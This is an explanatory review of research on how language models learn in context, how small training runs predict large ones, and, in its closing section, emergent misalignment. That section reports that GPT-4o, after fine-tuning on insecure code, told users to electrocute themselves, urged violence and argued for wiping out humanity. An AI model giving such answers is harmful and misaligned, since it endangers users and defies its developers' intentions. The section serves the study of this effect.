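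## In-context learning: whether large models use the algorithms found in small ones

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given "big: small, hot: cold, early:", a capable model will usually continue with "late". Researchers call this in-context learning and call the examples demonstrations. Studies of small transformers have suggested two detailed explanations. One is that a model runs gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, inside its layers. The other is that parts of its attention layers find earlier patterns in the text and continue them. Researchers have since looked for both mechanisms in language models with billions of parameters.

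### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Each step of gradient descent calculates how the error changes with each parameter, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed that a single attention layer can make the same prediction that one such step would produce when the task is to fit a linear rule to numbers.

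Suppose the demonstrations are the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the prompt asks which number goes with 4. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 8. Gradient descent fits a model that multiplies the input by a weight $w$, starting from $w = 0$. For $N$ pairs, the error is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and one step of size $\eta$ changes the weight by

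$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

With $w = 0$, the sum is −(2 + 8 + 18) = −28. A step size of 0.2 gives a new weight of 0.2/3 × 28, or about 1.87, so the prediction for 4 is about 7.47.

An attention layer can reach the same number without calculating a weight. It computes a query from the token it is updating, and a key and a value from each token it draws on. It multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. In the construction, each token holds one pair. The key is $x_i$, the query is 4, and the value is $w x_i - y_i$, which is $-y_i$ when the starting weight is zero.

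| Pair | Key × query | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | −4 | −32 |
| (3, 6) | 12 | −6 | −72 |
| Sum | | | −112 |

The layer multiplies the sum by 0.2/3, which gives −7.47, and the output step flips the sign. The two methods give the same result because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent multiplies each input by its label, adds up the products and then multiplies by 4, while the attention layer multiplies each input by 4 first.

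More layers can perform more steps. The first layer also subtracts from each demonstration's label the part that the new weight already accounts for, so the labels 2, 4 and 6 become about 0.13, 0.27 and 0.4. A second layer of the same kind fits these remainders and raises the prediction to 7.96, exactly as a second step of gradient descent would.

Unlike an ordinary language model, the construction leaves out softmax, the operation that turns the matches between keys and queries into positive weights that add up to 1. It also puts each input and its label in the same token, whereas in text they are usually separate.

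### What small transformers learn

Von Oswald and colleagues built these weights by hand, then checked whether training would produce them. They trained a single linear attention layer (one without softmax) on random regression problems, typically with ten demonstrations of ten numbers each. The trained layer's error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights matched the hand-built ones after a simple rescaling.

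The layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way, with errors that grew quickly on inputs larger than those in training. The worked example would fail this way too if all its numbers were ten times larger. A step size of 0.2 would then be far too big, and the prediction would be about 7,467 instead of 80. The shared failure is good evidence that the layer uses gradient descent, because two different algorithms could easily agree on familiar data but make different errors on unfamiliar data. The match was still good but less close with softmax and other standard components, and after slight changes to the architecture.

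*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that, when inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, the single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss performs one gradient step from zero. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer performs a gradient step that corrects for this. Even when the labels come from a non-linear function, the best layer takes a gradient step towards a linear rule.

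The last of these results suggests that the small model takes a gradient step because its architecture allows few alternatives. The best predictor for noisy linear data requires inverting a matrix, which one linear layer can't do, and a gradient step is the best of the options it has. A language model has far more options, though Mahankali and colleagues point out that it also has to handle many tasks at once, so its capacity for any one of them may be fairly small.

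Von Oswald and colleagues found that toy transformers with more layers beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 demonstrations. They then retrained the output step for each layer so they could read a prediction from each one.

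The transformer's predictions improved too quickly from layer to layer for gradient descent. They resembled those of a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Fu and colleagues compared them with iterative Newton, a second-order method that roughly squares its relative error at each step, so an error of 30% becomes 9%, then 0.81%. Gradient descent with a fixed step size removes at best a roughly constant fraction of the error per step. Each middle layer of the transformer matched about three Newton steps, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. On inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still performed well.

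Fu and colleagues don't claim that the transformer runs iterative Newton specifically, since another method that estimates curvature fits about as well. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitated iterative Newton, so the two explanations are more alike than they sound. Still, plain gradient descent stopped being the best description of the algorithm when the toy transformer got deeper, even though the task was still regression rather than language.

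### Pre-trained weights and the construction

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They separated two hypotheses that earlier work had tended to conflate. The weaker one is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the construction establishes for linear regression. The stronger one is that ordinary pre-training produces weights that do this for any well-defined task, which doesn't follow from the weaker one.

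The difference in training is one reason to doubt the stronger hypothesis. Researchers trained the toy transformers only on sequences of inputs and labels, and tested them on the same family of problems. This training rewarded only learning from demonstrations. LLaMA-7B learned to predict the next token in ordinary text, where lists of solved problems are presumably a small part of the data.

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's weights with the construction. LLaMA represents a token with 4,096 numbers. If an input and a label each used that many, the construction's key and query matrices would each contain 4,096 ones among about 67 million entries, so more than 99.99% of each matrix would be zeros. In LLaMA's actual matrices, a much smaller share of the weights is close to zero.

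That comparison is weaker than it looks. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that their construction isn't unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match. Two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is almost entirely zeros. LLaMA's key and query matrices could therefore look nothing like the constructed ones and still perform the same computation.

The scaling factor $\eta/N$ is a more serious problem because the construction stores it in a fixed matrix, while $N$, the number of demonstrations, changes from prompt to prompt. If the worked example listed each pair twice, gradient descent would still predict 7.47, but a layer with the factor fixed at 0.2/3 would predict 14.93. Softmax might help, since it averages over tokens instead of summing, but the construction doesn't include it.

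### What the order of the demonstrations rules out

Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the demonstrations before each weight update, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews, a collection of news items sorted by topic, in ten different orders. Its output probabilities changed with the order, so the model can't have been running exact full-batch gradient descent on the demonstrations.

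Other learning methods do depend on order. Fu and colleagues describe online gradient descent, which updates the weight after each pair and, with the step size they give, fits the latest pair exactly. Order makes no difference in the worked example because every pair gives a weight of 2. If the last pair were (3, 9) instead of (3, 6), the method would end on that pair with a weight of 3 and predict 12. In reverse order it would end on (1, 2) with a weight of 2 and predict 8. Full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 would predict 9.87 in either order.

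The order argument therefore excludes full-batch gradient descent but not sequential methods in general. Shen and colleagues recognise this and mention an earlier construction that updates on one demonstration at a time. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common training methods that can process data in small batches, and found that in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either. This is evidence against those two methods with the settings tested. It is weaker evidence against a sequential method inside the model, because the effect of order depends on the step size, which is unknown. A large step gives the latest demonstration a lot of influence, while a very small one makes order almost irrelevant.

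### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets. They either put up to eight demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations and left them out of the prompt. They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens between the two methods. Gradient descent might happen only on a small model inside LLaMA, and nobody knows which parameters would hold that model, so they also tried fine-tuning a single value matrix in a middle or deep layer.

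In-context learning shared more top tokens with itself when the demonstrations were reordered than it did with the fine-tuned versions. But most pairs of fine-tuned versions with different learning rates and training lengths also had little overlap, even though all of them were trained by gradient descent. Low overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that their mechanisms are different.

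Fine-tuning also made 200 passes over at most eight examples, whereas the construction takes only one step per layer. The model probably overfitted. Its accuracy on AGNews was 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512. Shen and colleagues did not search every group of parameters, and they concede that the stronger hypothesis may be too general to test fairly. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

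Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, used a better control to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change a language model's internal numbers in similar ways. They repeated the comparison on a pre-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and on untrained transformers, which can't learn in context. If the similarity came from a learned mechanism, the untrained transformers should have shown much less of it.

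The pre-trained model mostly did not show much more similarity between the two kinds of learning than an untrained one. One measure compares the direction in which each kind of learning changes the output of the attention layers, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five datasets, the pre-trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, and the untrained one scored between 0.04 and 0.18. On a similar measure for attention patterns, the pre-trained model scored 0.31 against the untrained model's 0.05 on one dataset, but the two were within 0.08 of each other on the other four.

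Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning adjusts a layer using information from all the layers after it, while in-context learning can use only what earlier layers have computed. When they changed gradient descent so that each layer learned only from its own prediction, the average score on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

Most of this evidence concerns gradient descent on the language model's own parameters, whereas in the toy transformers it acts on a tiny linear model that exists only within the layers' computation. Deutch and colleagues warn that researchers use the same name for both. The claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole model looks weak after these tests. Researchers have tested the claim about a small internal model less thoroughly, because they have had to guess where in LLaMA to look for it.

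### An equivalence that holds for any weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is always equivalent to a change in the block's weights. Let $W$ be the first matrix of the small network that follows attention in the block, $A(x)$ the attention output for a query $x$ on its own, and $A(C,x)$ the output when the demonstrations $C$ come before it. Removing the demonstrations has no effect on the block's final output if $W$ changes by

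$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\bigl(A(C,x) - A(x)\bigr)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

This is easy to check with single numbers. Suppose $W$ is 5 and the attention output is 2 without the demonstrations and 3 with them. With the demonstrations, the network computes 5 × 3 = 15. The formula adds 2.5 to $W$, so without the demonstrations the network computes 7.5 × 2 = 15.

The theorem covers transformers with random weights, prompts that contain no task, and other kinds of network, such as recurrent ones, provided that $A(x)$ isn't zero. Dherin and colleagues also describe the weight changes that build up with each token as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix has this form for a suitably chosen loss. The equivalence is therefore not evidence that a model is reducing its error on the demonstrations.

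The weight change also depends on the query, so each new token needs its own, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. In a one-layer transformer, the researchers could approximate these separate changes with a single fixed one, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100.

The evidence that the changes amount to learning comes from a separate experiment, in which Dherin and colleagues compared them with ordinary fine-tuning. They found that both reduced the error in similar ways and pushed the weights in similar directions. However, they used a transformer trained on linear regression instead of a language model, which is the same gap Shen and colleagues had objected to.

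### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads are a simpler mechanism, which researchers first found in transformers with two attention layers and no other processing layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which match and copy information independently. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text mentions "Vera Lindqvist" and later reaches "Vera" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Vera" the first time and makes "Lindqvist" more probable. The induction head can find that token because a head in an earlier layer has added information to each token about the one before it.

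The gradient-descent and induction-head explanations are compatible. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer toy transformer still matched one step of gradient descent. Its first layer appeared to copy each label into the token containing its input, much as an induction head relies on copying in an earlier layer.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads also play a major role in the in-context learning of large models. Tracing the exact mechanism through the weights is much harder in these models, so the paper identifies induction heads by whether they complete repeated sequences.

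Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries information about the task as a whole, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then run the model on a prompt whose answers have been shuffled, so that the demonstrations no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Copying from the prompt would not be enough, because the opposite of "early" may not appear there.

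The two groups of heads are largely separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so disabling the strongest induction heads may also disable some useful function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their output with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened as models grew. A study of only the smallest model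 would have been misleading about which heads matter at 7 billion parameters.

According to Yin and Steinhardt, model size isn't the main reason for the disagreement with the 2022 work, which measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads seem to help a model use a long text, which is different from working out a task from ten examples.

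The comparison may favour function-vector heads slightly, because the researchers selected them by their effect on prompts with demonstrations but selected induction heads by their response to repeated random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The function-vector scores didn't rise steadily with model size either, and they were very low in Llama 2, one of the two largest models.

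Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on tasks with demonstrations began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a model develop the more complex one. Disabling heads in a finished model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training to see how function-vector heads then develop.

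## Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Developers use small proxy models to choose the data, architecture and settings for a large training run, and they can often choose well without knowing how the model works inside. Predictions from small models have their best record in this use, especially when predicting loss. They are less reliable for scores on particular tasks.

### Scaling laws

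A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, it is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little text. To fit the law, a researcher trains models of several sizes on several amounts of text and records each final loss. A program then searches for the values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that bring the formula closest to the measurements.

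Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model must be trained on less text. With the best balance between model size and amount of text, the loss above $E$ falls as a power of the computation, with the exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.15, and ten times the computation reduces the loss above $E$ by about 29%.

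Small training runs have led to conflicting conclusions about how to split additional compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed it trained their models on too little text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how the researchers counted parameters and tuned their small models.

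Scaling laws have still produced some impressive predictions. According to König and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with computation as its only variable, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company used this law to accurately predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

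OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. Most were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Outsiders can't reproduce the predictions because the company did not publish the model's size, data or training computation.

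The small and large runs behind these predictions also used the same training recipe. König and colleagues cite several studies in which a scaling law held only while the mixture of training data stayed the same. A developer also can't learn from an accurate prediction whether another dataset would have been better, since nobody trained the large model on that dataset.

### Choosing the training data

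In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small models react to training data as large ones do. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, giving each model text in proportion to its size, so computation grew with roughly the square of the parameter count. The 57-million-parameter model was 13 times smaller than the largest model and used 175 times less computation. Across the ten datasets, its losses on six test sets generally correlated strongly with those of the largest model. The 40-million-parameter model used 370 times less computation than the largest, and its correlation stayed high on four of the test sets but weakened on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

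Small models were informative even on some tests where they did no better than guessing. A model may pick the wrong ending for a story every time and still give the right ending more probability after training on one dataset than on another. This difference affects the loss but not the accuracy.

A high correlation is of limited help in choosing between two good datasets, because the ten datasets ranged from single sources such as Wikipedia to text selected for particular tasks, and datasets that differ greatly are easy to rank. In another experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select the training text for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy did better than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's computation.

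Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often results from small models correctly predict which of two training datasets will work better for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, the better one was the one that gave the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which need roughly 2% of the computation of the largest models, predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

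Some of the errors probably did little harm, because the two datasets were nearly equal. For some datasets, scores from repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had standard deviations of up to two percentage points on most tasks, so even results from the large models can't always show which of two nearly equal datasets is better.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, and none did better than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation. A scaling law can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. This advantage may have been too small to make up for the extra computation needed to train at several sizes and the errors in the fitted curves.

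The amount of computation needed depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could rank datasets for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less computation than the target models. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, anything smaller than a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model was of little use.

### When the learning rate changes the winner

Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets using the same training settings for all of them at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers tune the learning rate and other settings to suit the dataset they have chosen, so the best dataset is the one that performs best after tuning.

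Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a widely used collection of web text, and on a version from which they had removed more of the repetition. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better when they raised the rate slightly.

They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$, the step changes the loss on the test data by about

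$$\Delta L \approx -a\eta + c\eta^2$$

Here $a$ is large when the training data pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the test data, and $c$ measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose $a$ is 10 and $c$ is 40 for dataset A, while $a$ is 8 and $c$ is 20 for dataset B. The table gives the change in loss (lower is better).

| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B | Better dataset |
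|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.096 | −0.078 | A |
| 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.75 | B |
| Best rate for each dataset | −0.625 | −0.80 | B |

Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They ranked 23 datasets using small models, then again using larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones.

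The worked example shows that this remedy doesn't always work, because the lowest learning rate favours A even though B is better when each dataset has its best rate. Wang and colleagues prove that low rates preserve the order of datasets in a simplified network, if it is wide enough. Their evidence for language models is experimental and comes from more than 20,000 training runs, none with a model larger than 1 billion parameters.

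The two teams' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, almost the same as the 80% in *DataDecide*. Magnusson and colleagues call this level of accuracy a strong baseline, while Wang and colleagues consider it poor. A correlation of 0.92 would mean that about 88% of pairs are in the right order.

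### Why small models need more tuning

Many researchers have concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model left out of the fit. At each size they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best. With four combinations per size, the results showed no regular pattern, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger model's loss badly. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law.

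Other details mattered less. Every way of counting parameters that the team tried gave a reasonable law, although researchers have argued at length about which ones to count. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

Small models need so many attempts because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one.

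With few attempts, small models usually end up further from the best loss they can reach than large ones do. This makes the fitted curve too steep and exaggerates the benefit of size. The shortfall also depends on luck at each size, so the points may not lie on a smooth curve.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many settings, or combinations of settings, independently affect the loss near its best value. This number, $\gamma$, falls towards 1 as models grow. After $M$ random attempts, the expected gap to the best loss is proportional to $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Quadrupling the attempts cuts the gap to a sixteenth if $\gamma$ is 1, but only to half if $\gamma$ is 4.

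Small runs take little compute. A 4-million-parameter model, for example, trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. This gives researchers a reason to put much more of their tuning effort into the smallest models.

But Lourie and colleagues recommend their method only for comparing models trained on the same data. With the data fixed, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so a researcher can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities, so these results don't settle the dispute about choosing datasets.

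### How far a fitted curve can reach

Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable far from the data. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.40. The improvement halves each time. If that continues, the loss will approach an irreducible value of 2.20, and a model trained with 1,000 times the computation of the third should reach about 2.23. If the third loss had been 2.42 instead, the same method would give an irreducible loss of 2.27 and a prediction of 2.29, so an error of 0.02 in one measurement changes the prediction by about 0.06.

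Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but diverged at larger ones, because the estimates of the irreducible loss, $E$, varied widely. At a large enough size, comparing two designs by their fitted curves mostly means comparing two poor estimates of $E$.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The original transformer had the layers after each attention step and each small feedforward network ("post-norm"), while later designs put them before ("pre-norm"). The team trained hundreds of models of each kind at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. A run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134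 million or about 65,000 at 4 million, so the experiment took about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters.

Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, even though the team made more attempts to tune it at the two smaller sizes. Its sensitivity to settings also decreased less as the models grew. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested, which matches the field's eventual choice.

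Extrapolation alone would not have settled which design was better. When the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the fitted curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at sizes beyond those they tested. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at sizes close to those they tested, which seems sensible. But they already knew the answer, and the method would be more convincing if it predicted the answer to a question that was still open.

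### Carrying a learning rate to a wider model

A learning rate tuned on a small model makes a much wider one overshoot when both are trained with the Adam method. Each number that a layer produces is a sum over all the layer's inputs, so in a model 16 times wider, 16 times as many weights contribute to it. Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the width. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the layer's output changes about 16 times as much.

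The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, compensates for this. With Adam, it makes the learning rate of the internal matrices inversely proportional to the width, and it adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. If the best rate for these matrices is 0.004 at a width of 256, µP sets it to 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. Each step then changes the layer outputs by about the same amount at both widths, so the developer can tune the narrow model and convert its settings for the wide one.

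Khaddaj and colleagues describe µP as very useful in practice. Another approach is to fit a scaling law to the best learning rates. Lourie and colleagues suspect that many such methods work reasonably well because large models are not very sensitive to the exact learning rate. They add that µP might itself change how this sensitivity varies with model size.

### From loss to task scores

Users care about what a model can do, and a lower loss doesn't always improve a particular skill. Magnusson and colleagues' main scaling-law method handles this in two steps. It first predicts the loss from the computation, then converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

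$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

If all the small models lie on the flat lower part of the curve, their scores say little about where the steep part begins.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the others were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

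The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although both teams used several of the same datasets.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models, and it counts a task as predictable only if the scores fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with an S-shaped curve fails that test even if a better method could predict it. The figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of all tasks that could ever be predicted, and Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty. Still, a developer can't assume that a given task will be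 predictable.

Predicting a large model's multiple-choice accuracy requires predicting the probabilities it will give to the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 20% and the strongest wrong one 15%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model does.

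### Emergent abilities and strict scores

Some abilities seem absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Researchers call these abilities emergent and disagree about how many of the jumps are real. Khaddaj and colleagues recount a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that the jumps are a mirage caused by strict scores such as accuracy.

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{30}$.

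| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

Suppose a model is scored on whether it gets every token of a 30-token answer right, and its errors are independent. Raising its per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves its errors but only raises its exact-match score from about 0.1% to 4%. A slightly smaller gain, from 0.90 to 0.99, raises the score from 4% to 74%. Anyone who looked only at exact matches would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

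*DataDecide* gives evidence that a finer score can reveal progress that accuracy hides. On two sets of programming exercises, the accuracy of small models was almost useless for choosing between datasets. But the probability the small models gave to correct solutions predicted, about 80% of the time, which of two datasets would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

Models of different sizes also appear to learn in a similar order. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions mostly followed how common each word is. Later they followed the frequencies of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. The order was the same at every size and in three architectures. Word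 frequency, sequence frequency and the word's similarity in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words.

That is good evidence that small and large models learn ordinary word prediction in a similar way. It is weak evidence against emergent abilities, because a skill such as long multiplication affects so few words in ordinary text that it could appear suddenly without changing the 98% much.

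Changing the score doesn't always remove the jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite a study in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". In *DataDecide*, using a finer score for the small models did not help with predictions on two sets of maths problems. The predictions became good only when the researchers scored the 1-billion-parameter models by probability too. That changes the question from which model solves more problems to which assigns a higher probability to the right solutions.

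Trends can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 did very well. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

Some unwanted behaviours, like some useful skills, appear only above a certain model size, so smaller proxies do not exhibit them. A proxy might still show the probability of such a behaviour rising before anyone sees it, but only if the researcher knows which outputs to measure.

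Both sides are partly right, because they are often answering different questions. The probability a model gives to each correct token may rise steadily while the model's usefulness jumps. A program with one wrong token out of 30 may not run, so exact match can be the right score for someone who needs the program.

Token probabilities aren't enough to predict that score either, because real errors aren't independent. If a model gets 90% of its answers entirely right and the other 10% entirely wrong, its average token accuracy is 90% and its exact-match score is also 90%, not the 4% in the table. To predict a large model's score, a researcher would also have to know how its errors cluster, and the clustering may change with size.

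## Emergent misalignment: a behaviour that changes with model size

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" means that the model's behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. "Emergent" here means that nobody trained the harmful behaviour directly, not that it appears suddenly as models grow, which is what the word means for abilities. Researchers disagree about whether model size matters at all, and the answer affects how far they can rely on small open models to study the effect.

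### The original experiment and its questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects. In some of its answers, listed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to someone who wanted money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

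The researchers also trained control models, one on secure code and another on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The controls did not show the effect, so neither fine-tuning on code nor the security flaws alone can explain it, and the apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter.

An LLM judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count.

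The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect a selection effect, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own replication with GPT-4o supports this. On "What is your wish?", the model trained on insecure code scored 32 points lower for alignment than the one trained on secure code. On a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, the difference was only 2 points. The average difference was 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48. Only 7.5% of the insecure model's answers to the eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure model, so they replicated the effect but not the 20% rate.

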